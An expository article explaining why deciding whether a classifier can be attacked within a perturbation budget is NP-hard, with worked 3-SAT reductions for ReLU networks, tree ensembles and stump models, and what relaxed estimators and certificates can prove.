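# Deciding whether a classifier can be attacked within a budget: why the exact answer is NP-hard, and how relaxed estimators replace it

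## What it means to ask whether a classifier can be attacked within a budget

A classifier is a function that assigns a category to an input, such as a photograph or a program file. An evasion attack changes a few pixels or bytes of the input, without changing the classifier, so that the classifier returns a different category. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks, and research on the subject then grew very quickly.

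The practice also occurs outside laboratories. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) describes stalkerware whose makers alter the program file so that a detector no longer flags the recording of phone calls. The makers leave the less alarming GPS-tracking label in place, so the program passes for parental-control software.

An attacker who can change the input without limit always succeeds, because they can replace a photograph with a different one. The question is therefore only interesting when the attacker has a budget, meaning a limit on how much they may change. Yang and colleagues use "attackability" to mean how far a classifier's output can move under input changes of bounded size.

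### Scores, margins and budgets

Most classifiers compute one or more scores and use them to choose an output. A binary classifier computes one score f(x) and compares it with a threshold, usually zero. A multi-class classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A multi-label classifier, like the stalkerware detector, gives a separate yes or no for each of m labels, so one file can have several labels.

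The margin is how far the correct output's score exceeds the threshold or the highest competing score. With a threshold of 0, a score of 5 gives a margin of 5. If the correct label is "cat" and it scores 2.1 against 1.8 for "dog", the margin is 0.3. If the classifier is already wrong, the margin is negative.

The attacker adds a vector δ, called the perturbation, to the input x, which changes it to x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ, and three norms are the most common in the literature. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), these norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The budget ε is the largest norm allowed, so the inputs the attacker can reach form a ball of radius ε around x.

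The choice of norm affects which pixels an attack changes. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) reports image experiments in which the smallest perturbations affected a few pixels in norms close to ℓ1 and spread over the whole image in norms close to ℓ∞.

Researchers choose ε mostly by custom. They usually test classifiers on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 or 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) at 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found no stated reasons for these choices. Meng and colleagues point out that a negligible budget makes the test meaningless, while a very large one allows inputs that really belong to another class.

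### Four questions that share a name

"How attackable is this classifier?" can mean at least four things.

Given a classifier, an input x and a budget ε, the decision question is whether any perturbation within the budget changes the output, that is, whether some x′ satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f now stands for the category returned. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls a network robust at x if the correct class outscores every rival throughout the ε-ball around x. For a multi-class classifier that is right at x, the question can therefore be answered by finding the smallest margin in the ball and checking its sign.

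Definitions differ in what they compare the classifier's new output with. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses the classifier's old output, whereas Risse and colleagues use the correct label. Under the second definition, an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure at a budget of zero.

In the optimisation version of the question, there is no fixed budget ε, and the goal is to find the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the output. This is the distance from x to the decision boundary. An exact procedure for the decision question can also find this distance by binary search. The search starts with a budget known to be large enough to change the output, then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval and keeps the half that contains the distance. Twenty rounds narrow the interval to about a millionth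 of its starting length.

The count question, which applies to multi-label classifiers, is how many labels a single perturbation can flip. Knowing that each label can be flipped on its own is not enough to answer it. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and label A is on when the number is above −0.5, while label B is on when it is below 0.5. With a budget of 1, the attacker can flip A by lowering the number or B by raising it, but no single change flips both, so the count is 1.

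The expectation question is about a population of inputs rather than a single one: for what share of the data does some perturbation within ε produce a wrong output? Risse and colleagues call this share on a test set the robust error, and plot it against ε to get a robustness curve. The average is over inputs, each with its own worst perturbation, rather than over random perturbations.

The ranking of classifiers by robust error can change with ε. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Risse and colleagues, a model trained on attacked inputs had a robust error of 38% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, compared with 43% for a model trained with a "robust loss". At 4/255 the order reversed, with errors of 68% and 57% respectively. These percentages come from attacks that may miss some vulnerable inputs, so the true errors could be higher and the exact crossing point is uncertain. The same paper shows that such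 reversals are possible by constructing, for any two disjoint sets of budgets, data and a pair of classifiers whose order differs between the sets. Yet 12 of the 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed reported a single budget.

### The case with a formula

For a linear binary classifier, with score f(x) = w·x + b, all of this reduces to arithmetic. Suppose the score at x is positive. To change the output, the attacker needs a δ for which w·δ is at most −f(x). How much can a perturbation of a given size move w·δ? The dual norm of w is by definition the answer for size 1: the largest value of w·v over all v with norm at most 1. A perturbation of size r can therefore lower the score by at most r times the dual norm, and some perturbation achieves exactly that. The smallest one that reaches the boundary has size

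|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other. The formula is older than the literature on neural-network attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the general version to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis on projecting a point onto a hyperplane.

Take w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 0.5). The score is 3 + 2 = 5.

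| Norm on δ | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Smallest perturbation | Lowest score within a budget of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, −1.25) | 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) | 5 − 5.6 = −0.6 |

So for the same classifier, a budget of 0.8 permits an attack in ℓ∞ but not in ℓ2 or ℓ1. The ℓ∞ attack moves both coordinates by 0.8, which gives it an ℓ2 length of about 1.13, over the ℓ2 budget. A vector's ℓ∞ norm never exceeds its ℓ2 norm, which never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, so at equal ε an ℓ∞ budget allows every perturbation that an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget allows, and more. A claim of robustness at 0.8 therefore needs to specify the norm.

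A linear classifier with several classes needs one such division for each rival class, and the smallest result is the distance. The expectation question is no harder, since we can answer it by applying the formula to every test input and counting those that can be attacked within the budget.

The linear case also shows why withstanding random noise is weak evidence that a classifier can withstand a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. Franceschi and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier with randomly oriented weights in d dimensions, random ℓ2 noise must be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the output with appreciable probability. With 10,000 input coordinates, that is a factor of about 100, up to constants.

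### Short proofs, and the lack of them

No such formula exists for neural networks, and the decision question is NP-hard. The term comes from complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input.

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) explains this as a number of steps within a fixed polynomial in the length of the input. For an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. In the attack problem, the input consists of the classifier's weights, the point x and the budget ε.

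NP (nondeterministic polynomial time) is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of Sudoku, which is tedious to solve but quick to check.

The answer "attackable" has a short proof of this sort, which is the perturbed input itself. Anyone can measure its distance from x, run the classifier on it once and see the output change. The perturbed input must also have a short description, which Marro and Lombardi guarantee by assuming that every input fits into a fixed number of bits, as image files do.

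The claim that no perturbation within the budget changes a classifier's output covers every point in the ball, and checking one point proves nothing about the others. There are too many points to check individually. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can take at least 26 grey levels, which makes more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ candidate images. Deciding whether the claim is true is a problem in coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short proofs, because a single successful attack refutes it. Whether true claims of this kind always have short proofs too is an open question, and most complexity theorists expect that they do not.

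The gap between the two kinds of proof also exists outside machine learning. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Anyone with the data could check its length. Proving that no shorter trip existed took until May 2004, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

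*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts complete decision procedures for neural networks in the NP-complete class, while *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes what complete verifiers certify as coNP-complete. These descriptions are consistent because the first concerns whether a counterexample exists and the second concerns whether none exists. A procedure that always settles one question also settles the other.

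A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, then a fast algorithm for B would also solve A quickly, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that attacking a classifier is hard, one therefore translates a known hard problem into an attack problem, not the reverse.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true, is NP-complete. Richard Karp recalls in *P Versus NP* that his 1972 paper turned reductions into a general technique, which has since linked thousands of problems.

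"NP-hard" therefore means "no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP", and that condition is still needed. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability. In November both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have long regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Neither development resolves P versus NP, as Eurasia Review notes.

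NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every classifier, input and budget, but the problem may still be easy for a particular classifier. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose the networks in their proof to make the reduction work, regardless of how likely such networks are to arise in practice.

The exact answer is easy to find for some inputs to real networks. A ReLU network, built from affine maps and the function max(0, z), is linear (plus a constant) within each of many regions of the input space. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) therefore applies the formula for linear classifiers inside the region that contains x. If the decision boundary given by the formula is at least as near to x as the edge of the region, the distance to that boundary is the exact answer. If the edge is nearer,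 the method shows only that no perturbation smaller than the distance to the edge can work. How often the method gives an exact answer depends on the network, and it works better on networks trained to have large regions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge for exact tools in general.

### What a cheaper answer can prove

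When an exact assessment takes too much computation, practitioners compute a surrogate estimator instead. There are three kinds of surrogates, and they support very different conclusions.

| Surrogate | What its answer proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on attackability (a search for an attack) | A successful attack proves that at least this much damage is possible | A failed search does not prove that the classifier is safe |
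| Upper bound on attackability (a certificate) | A certificate proves that no more than this much damage is possible | A failure to certify does not prove that an attack exists |
| Score without a guarantee | Nothing about any single input; it may rank classifiers usefully | Neither that an attack exists nor that none does |

Meng and colleagues call a verifier sound if it never misses a violation and complete if it never raises a false alarm. An exact assessment needs both. Recent tools mostly give up completeness to handle larger networks, so they certify some inputs and leave others uncertified without determining whether an attack exists. When a paper reports distances, the upper and lower bounds switch, because a successful attack gives a lower bound on attackability but an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

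The linear example shows how far apart the bounds can be. Suppose an analyst does not know the ℓ2 formula. A crude search that changes only the second coordinate finds an attack of size 1.25. A crude certificate, which replaces the ℓ2 norm of w (5) with the larger ℓ1 norm (7), rules out every attack smaller than 5/7, or about 0.71. Both results are correct, but they do not settle whether an attack exists for ℓ2 budgets between 0.71 and 1.25, although the true distance is 1.

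The raw margin alone does not guarantee that x is safe within a given budget. Multiplying w by ten raises the margin at x from 5 to 50 but changes neither the classifier's decisions nor any distance in the table.

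## Why the exact question is NP-hard for neural networks

Proofs that attacking a network is NP-hard usually start from 3-SAT, the restricted form of satisfiability mentioned earlier. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The formula

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3)

has two clauses. Making x1 true and the other two variables false satisfies both. Giving all three variables the same value fails one clause, and the remaining assignments all work. With k variables there are 2ᵏ assignments to consider.

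A ReLU network can evaluate such a formula if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Finding an input that makes the network output "satisfied" is then at least as hard as solving the formula. The details of this argument have caused trouble, mostly because a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which stand for neither true nor false.

### Turning a formula into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the reduction that later authors repaired and extended. Their problem, now usually called the reachability problem, is to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one given set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. An ℓ∞ attack is a special case, because "no coordinate changes by more than the budget" and "this rival scores at least as high as the correct class" are both linear constraints.

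The reduction uses small pieces of network called gadgets. The negation gadget computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1. The clause gadget takes three literals q1, q2 and q3 and computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

If all three literals are 0, then y = 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one literal is 1, the expression inside the maximum is zero or negative, so the maximum is 0 and y = 1. The gadget needs a ReLU to cap y at 1. Without the cap, a clause with three true literals would contribute 3 and could make up for a failed clause elsewhere.

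The conjunction gadget adds up the clause outputs, and the output constraint requires the total to equal n, the number of clauses. Each clause contributes at most 1, so the total equals n only if every clause contributes 1.

For the formula above, the input (1, 0, 0) gives literal sums of 1 and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Both clause gadgets output 1, and the total is 2, as required. The input (1, 1, 1) gives sums of 3 and 0, so the total is only 1. Building the network takes a few operations per clause, so it can be done in polynomial time.

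### The gadget that accepted every formula

All of this assumes that each input is 0 or 1. Linear constraints cannot enforce this, because any set they define that contains 0 and 1 also contains every value in between. They can confine each input to the interval from 0 to 1, but the network itself has to exclude the values inside it.

Katz and colleagues therefore attached another gadget to each input, which computes

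max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. Here ε is a small tolerance that they chose for the proof, unrelated to the attacker's budget. They claimed that the output falls in this range only when x is within ε of 0 or of 1.

The gadget's output falls in this range for every x between 0 and 1. Near 0 the output is ε − x, and near 1 it is x − 1 + ε, neither of which exceeds ε. In between, for example at x = 0.5, both maxima are 0, so the output is 0, which is also allowed.

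This breaks the reduction. If every input is 0.5, every literal also equals 0.5, negated or not, so every clause sums to 1.5 and its gadget outputs 1. The total is then n, so the network accepts every formula, including unsatisfiable ones such as the formula with all eight possible clauses on three variables.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, identified the error and replaced the gadget with

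max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which must equal 0. The two maxima add up to |x − ½|, so the gadget outputs 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0.5 it outputs −½ and the input fails.

The two maxima in the repair are the original gadget with ε = ½, so the main change is to the requirement. For any ε up to ½, the original gadget reaches its largest value on the interval from 0 to 1, ε, only at the two endpoints. Requiring it to be at most ε therefore excludes nothing in that interval, but requiring it to equal ε would have worked because only the endpoints satisfy that.

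Sälzer and Lange note that Katz's group fixed the gadget slightly differently in an extended version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange also found a related mistake in a proof by Wenjie Ruan and colleagues, who treated every negative number as "false". Addition does not preserve that convention, because −3 and −1 are both "false", but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1.

### What counts as a short proof

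Showing that reachability is NP-complete also requires a short proof for every yes-answer. Katz and colleagues proposed using the input itself, since one can run the network on it and check the constraints. This is the same argument as for a perturbed image in the previous section, but there every input fitted into a fixed number of bits. Here the inputs are real numbers, and the only ones that work might have so many digits that writing them down takes exponential time, a possibility that Katz and colleagues gave no argument against.

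Sälzer and Lange avoided the difficulty by using a different proof. For each ReLU, the proof uses one bit to record whether the unit is active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs 0). With these states fixed, the whole network is an affine function. Each state also adds a linear inequality, since an active unit must receive a value of at least 0 and an inactive one a value of at most 0. The remaining problem is a linear program, a system of linear constraints that computers can solve in polynomial time.

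Sälzer and Lange (2022) also repaired the original argument in the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They pointed out that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. So if any input works, some input with a short description works too. They extended the result from ReLU to every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces.

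The difficulty comes from the number of possible patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. A network with 10 ReLUs has at most 1,024 patterns, and one can solve a linear program for each. More generally, reachability takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Many of these may be impossible for a given set of inputs, but the worst-case bound grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

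### One hidden layer and three weights

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

They fold all the gadgets into one sum. Let Lᵢ be the sum of the three literals in clause i, with 1 − x for a negated variable x. Their network computes

Σⱼ |xⱼ − ½| − Σᵢ max(0, 1 − Lᵢ)

on inputs between 0 and 1, and the output must equal k/2. The first sum can reach k/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second subtracts something whenever a clause fails. An absolute value takes two ReLUs and a clause takes one, so the hidden layer has 2k + n units.

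Reachability remains NP-hard even when all of a network's weights and biases come from the set {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational numbers c and d. Compressing a network to three weight values therefore does not, in general, avoid the worst case. The proof encodes "true" as the input 1/c and "false" as −d/c². With c = d = 1, the inputs are 1 and −1 and the only weights are −1, 0 and 1.

The two restrictions come from separate proofs. The three-weight construction has eight layers and two inputs for each variable, and an output constraint makes one input the negative of the other. Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks in which each ReLU has only one input with a non-zero weight, if other units are allowed to simply add their inputs.

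### The reduction as an attack within a budget

Deciding whether an attack exists is a special case of reachability, so it could be easier than the general problem. The proofs above require an output to equal an exact number, whereas a classifier only compares scores. To cover attacks, a reduction has to produce a classifier, a starting input and a budget.

The following construction does this by rescaling the one-hidden-layer network. Take a formula with k variables and n clauses, each clause on three different variables. The starting input is the centre (½, …, ½) and the ℓ∞ budget is ½, so the attacker can reach exactly the points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. The score is

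s(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ − n − Σⱼ (1 − 2|xⱼ − ½|),

where yᵢ is the output of the clause gadget for clause i. The classifier answers "yes" if s(x) is at least 0 and "no" otherwise.

Within the budget, the score s is never positive. Each yᵢ is at most 1, so Σᵢ yᵢ − n is at most 0. Each |xⱼ − ½| is at most ½, so the bracketed terms, which s subtracts, are at least 0. Therefore s equals 0 exactly when every clause gadget outputs 1 and every coordinate is 0 or 1, which is to say, when x is a satisfying assignment.

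At the centre, the literals in every clause sum to 1.5, so the clause part is 0. Each bracketed term is 1, so the score is −k and the answer is "no". A perturbation within the budget can change this answer exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Without the bracketed terms, the centre would already score 0, which is the same failure as in the original Reluplex proof.

Because yᵢ − 1 = −max(0, 1 − Lᵢ), the score also has the form

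s(x) = −k − Σᵢ max(0, 1 − Lᵢ) + 2 Σⱼ [max(0, xⱼ − ½) + max(0, ½ − xⱼ)].

Every maximum here acts on an affine function of the input, so one hidden layer of n + 2k ReLUs computes the score. For the two-clause formula, that is 8 units:

| Input | Literal sum, clause 1 | Literal sum, clause 2 | Total of the bracketed terms | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −3 |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
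| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

At (0.9, 0, 0), clause 1 falls short by 0.1 and the bracketed terms add a further penalty of 0.2. At (1, 1, 1), the bracketed terms add no penalty, but clause 2 fails completely.

With a threshold of 0, this classifier changes its answer only at isolated points, so a tiny rounding error would hide the attack. Moving the threshold to −½ fixes this. Suppose that rounding each coordinate of a point x within the budget to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that fails some clause. At x, each of that clause's three literals then equals the distance its coordinate moved in the rounding. If these distances add up to T, the clause lowers the score by at least 1 − T and the bracketed terms for its variables lower it by 2T, so s(x) is at most −1 − T, and therefore at most −1.

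So any point that scores above −1 rounds to a satisfying assignment. With the threshold at −½, the answer to the attack question stays the same for every formula, but the classifier now changes its output throughout a small region around each satisfying corner. For example, the point (0.9, 0, 0) scores −0.3 and is now a successful attack.

### Attacks in other norms and proofs of robustness

Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an ℓ∞ attack on a ReLU classifier exists is NP-complete. They use the same centre and the same budget of ½, but they count a coordinate above ½ as true and any other as false, rather than pushing the inputs into the corners.

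That rule needs a function that jumps from 0 to 1, and ReLU networks are continuous. The assumption of a fixed number of bits solves this problem as well. If distinct input values are always at least μ apart, the function

(max(0, z) − max(0, z − μ)) / μ

equals 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z ≥ μ, and no input can land on the slope in between. For values spaced 1/256 apart, the slope is 256. From such steps the proof builds "and", "or" and "not", and then the whole formula. The centre itself counts as all false, which might satisfy the formula, so the network includes a test that recognises the centre and always answers "no" there.

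The printed proof has a small error in its "or", which outputs 1 even when both inputs are 0 because the proof's step function equals 1 at zero. Using the step shown above instead, which equals 0 at zero, corrects this without affecting the rest of the argument.

Reading each truth value from the side of ½ on which its coordinate falls also makes it easy to change the norm. In 100 dimensions, the corners of the cube are at an ℓ2 distance of 5 from the centre, so an attacker with a budget of ½ can't reach them. The attacker can still move every coordinate by 0.05 in either direction, which is enough to express all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Marro and Lombardi prove NP-completeness for the other ℓp norms in this way. To handle these smaller changes, the score s would need an extra layer that stretches the inputs and clips them to the interval from 0 to 1.

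The same theorem holds for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class. It also holds for any family of polynomial-time classifiers that includes ReLU networks. The problem stays in NP for these families, however complicated the architecture, because checking an attack only requires running the classifier.

Proving robustness is therefore coNP-complete. If every robust input had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof too, and NP would equal coNP. Unless NP equals coNP, any sound method that produces such certificates will fail to certify some robust inputs, however long it searches.

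Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, also concludes that robustness is coNP-complete, but without assuming a fixed number of bits. To show that an input is not robust, he records the states of the ReLUs and the output constraint that fails, much as Sälzer and Lange do, and solves the resulting linear program. This works for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, whose balls have flat faces, but Wurm notes that it fails for ℓ2, where the budget is not a linear constraint. For ℓ2, finding the nearest point with the states fixed is instead a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time. Assuming a fixed number of bits covers all the norms at once but leaves the case of real-valued inputs open.

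Wurm's reduction handles the value ½ more neatly than the others. His network clips x to between 0 and 1, then computes 2·max(0, x − ½) for a variable and 2·max(0, ½ − x) for its negation. The two are never both positive, and at ½ both are 0, so a variable at ½ contributes nothing. In the original Reluplex proof, such a variable helped to satisfy every clause. The network adds up the literals in each clause, caps each sum at 1 and totals the results. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the total can reach n, the number of clauses. If not, every input leaves at least one clause at 0, so the total is at most n − 1. For the two-clause formula, the network outputs 0 at the centre, 1.8 at (0.9, 0, 0) and 2 at (1, 0, 0).

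Wurm then reduces the problem to whether two networks compute the same function, and from there to the robustness of a classifier with an infinite budget. This chain of reductions does not by itself establish hardness for a finite budget, which is the case that matters for attacks, but his network can be used to show it directly. If the input starts at the centre, where the total is 0, the ℓ∞ budget is ½, and the classifier changes its answer when the total reaches n − ½, then an attack exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

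### Training is one level harder

Training a robust classifier means finding weights that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation, so every training step has to consider attacks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) state in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding this perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They replace the attacker's fixed budget with a penalty that grows with the squared distance, and the ReLUs with smooth activation functions. If the penalty is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss, the loss minus the penalty is concave in the perturbed input, and gradient ascent finds its maximum. A large penalty corresponds to small perturbations, so the method provides only small to moderate robustness.

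With a fixed budget, robust training is probably harder than attacking. Marro and Lombardi place it in the class Σ₂ᴾ. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether some choice passes a quick check. In a Σ₂ᴾ problem, the choice must pass the check against every possible reply. For robust training, the choice is a set of parameters and the replies are the perturbations. Even confirming that proposed parameters are robust is a coNP problem.

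Suppose a ReLU network has adjustable parameters and a rule for which parameter values are allowed. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether any allowed values make the network robust at a given input x is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ. Their reduction splits the variables of a formula into two groups, one set by the parameters and the other by the perturbed input. The network changes its output when the formula is true.

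In the formula (a or b) and (a or not b), suppose a is a parameter and b comes from the input. If training sets a to true, the formula holds for either value of b, so an attack exists. Setting a to false makes the parameters robust, because b would then have to be both true and false to satisfy the formula. For larger formulas, finding robust parameters means searching over the possible settings and checking, for each one, that no input satisfies the formula.

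The rule about allowed parameters is essential because without it, training could set the last layer's weights to zero, which gives a constant classifier that is perfectly robust but useless. In the reduction, training can change only the parameters that represent variables, and each must be 0 or 1. (As printed, the theorem requires only that allowed parameters "imply" robustness, a condition that any forbidden choice satisfies trivially. The proof correctly requires parameters that are both allowed and robust.) The theorem therefore shows that some training problems with restricted parameters are this hard, but not that ordinary training on photographs is.

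Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers so often break published defences. Their suggestion is reasonable, and they point out that formulas with "for some … for every …" are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability. But the two classes differ only if an unproven conjecture that extends P ≠ NP is true, and the theorem only covers the worst case. A particular defence may have failed for other reasons, such as weak testing by the people who proposed it.

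The asymmetry can also be reversed if the defence operates while the classifier is in use. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack scheme runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags the input if the attack succeeds within ε. Suppose an attacker changes the output by moving x to a point x′ at most ε away. Distance is symmetric, so x lies within ε of x′ and has a different output. The exact attack on x′ therefore succeeds, and the scheme flags x′.

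To get past the check, the attacker needs a larger budget and must find a point whose own ε-ball contains no change of output. This is again a "for some … for every …" question, and Marro and Lombardi proved it Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Running the defence is only NP-hard, so in the worst case the attacker now has the harder problem. A much larger budget can still make the attack easy in practice.

This scheme requires the defender to solve an NP-hard problem for every incoming input, and it also flags honest inputs near the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier on a line outputs A below 0 and B above it, and ε is 1. If an attacker moves an input from −0.6 to 0.4, the scheme flags it, and the attacker would have to move it beyond 1 to succeed. But the scheme also flags the unaltered input at −0.6, because it is only 0.6 from the boundary.

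## Which classifiers and which approximations are still hard

The proofs so far concern ReLU networks. For other classifiers, the difficulty depends mostly on whether an attacker can work out the best change to each feature separately. This is possible with a linear classifier, which is why a formula exists. In the 3-SAT networks, the attacker has to consider the features together because each variable appears in several clauses, and a change that satisfies one clause may break another.

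### Trees, forests and stumps

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. The point of the box nearest to an input x matches x, except that each feature outside its allowed interval moves to the nearest edge of that interval. Suppose x = (1, 2), and a leaf with a different output requires the first feature to be at least 3 and the second to be at most 1. The smallest change is then (2, −1), which has size 3 in ℓ1, about 2.24 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞. Repeating this for every leaf with a different output and taking the smallest size gives the exact distance in polynomial time, whatever the norm.

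Random forests and gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. The attacker now needs a single point that lands in a suitable leaf of every tree, and 100 trees with 8 leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves. Many combinations are impossible because their boxes do not overlap, but *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that deciding whether any input gives a positive total is still NP-complete. The proof builds one tree for each clause of a 3-SAT formula. With T clauses, a tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and −T if it is false, so a single false clause makes the total negative. For the two-clause formula used earlier, the input (1, 0, 0) scores 1 + 1 = 2 and (1, 1, 1) scores 1 − 2 = −1.

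A tree that tests whether a feature exceeds 0.5 treats 0.5 itself as false, so that value causes no problem here. If every feature starts at 0.5, arbitrarily small increases can make any chosen set of variables true, so every assignment is within reach of any positive budget. Deciding whether a tree ensemble can be attacked within a budget is therefore NP-hard in all the usual norms.

The same paper notes that the ensembles produced by common learning methods may be easy to attack in practice. The standard exact attack is a mixed-integer linear program, in which variables stand for nodes of the trees and constraints keep the chosen leaves consistent. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that this program finds the exact smallest perturbation but can take up to an hour for one input. That may be acceptable for auditing a few inputs, but not for training,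 which needs a new attack on every example.

A decision stump is a tree with a single question. Grouping the stumps by the feature they test turns the score of a stump ensemble into

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d),

where each gⱼ is a step function of one feature. Whether this structure helps depends on the norm.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others. The attacker picks the lowest step that each gⱼ reaches within its range, and the sum of these steps is exactly the lowest possible score. An ℓ0 budget limits how many features change but not how far they move, so the attacker finds the largest drop each feature can produce and changes the features with the largest drops. Both procedures take polynomial time.

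An ℓ1 budget limits the total change across all features, and choosing which features to change is NP-hard. This follows from subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to exactly B. Each number a on the list becomes a feature that starts at 0 and a stump that lowers the score by a once the feature reaches a. The score starts at B − ½, and the budget is B. Making the score negative requires selecting numbers that add up to at least B, and the budget limits their sum to at most B, so an attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to B.

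With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and B = 9, the attacker moves two features by 3 and 6, and the score falls from 8.5 to −0.5. With B = 10, no subset of the numbers sums to 10, so the classifier is robust. The same construction works for ℓ2 if the thresholds lie at √a instead of a, rounded finely enough that different totals stay distinct. A similar change works for the other norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

Stump ensembles are hard in a milder sense than tree ensembles, because they are hard only when the numbers have many digits, while the 3-SAT proof for tree ensembles uses small numbers throughout. If the distance from the input to every threshold is a multiple of 0.001 and the ℓ1 budget is 0.3, only about 300 sizes of total change need to be considered. A table that records the largest drop in the ensemble's output for each size, updated one feature at a time, solves the problem quickly.

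The choice of norm matters for defences too. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* cites an experiment in which training against a fast ℓ0 attack made a tree ensemble weaker against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

### Other additive models

Stump ensembles are generalised additive models, which sum one function per feature. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) classifies the complexity of the ℓ0 attack problem, which is to find the fewest features whose change alters the prediction. If each feature has a fixed number of possible values, the problem takes polynomial time whatever the functions are, because one can try every value of each feature separately. The same holds for cubic splines, even on continuous inputs.

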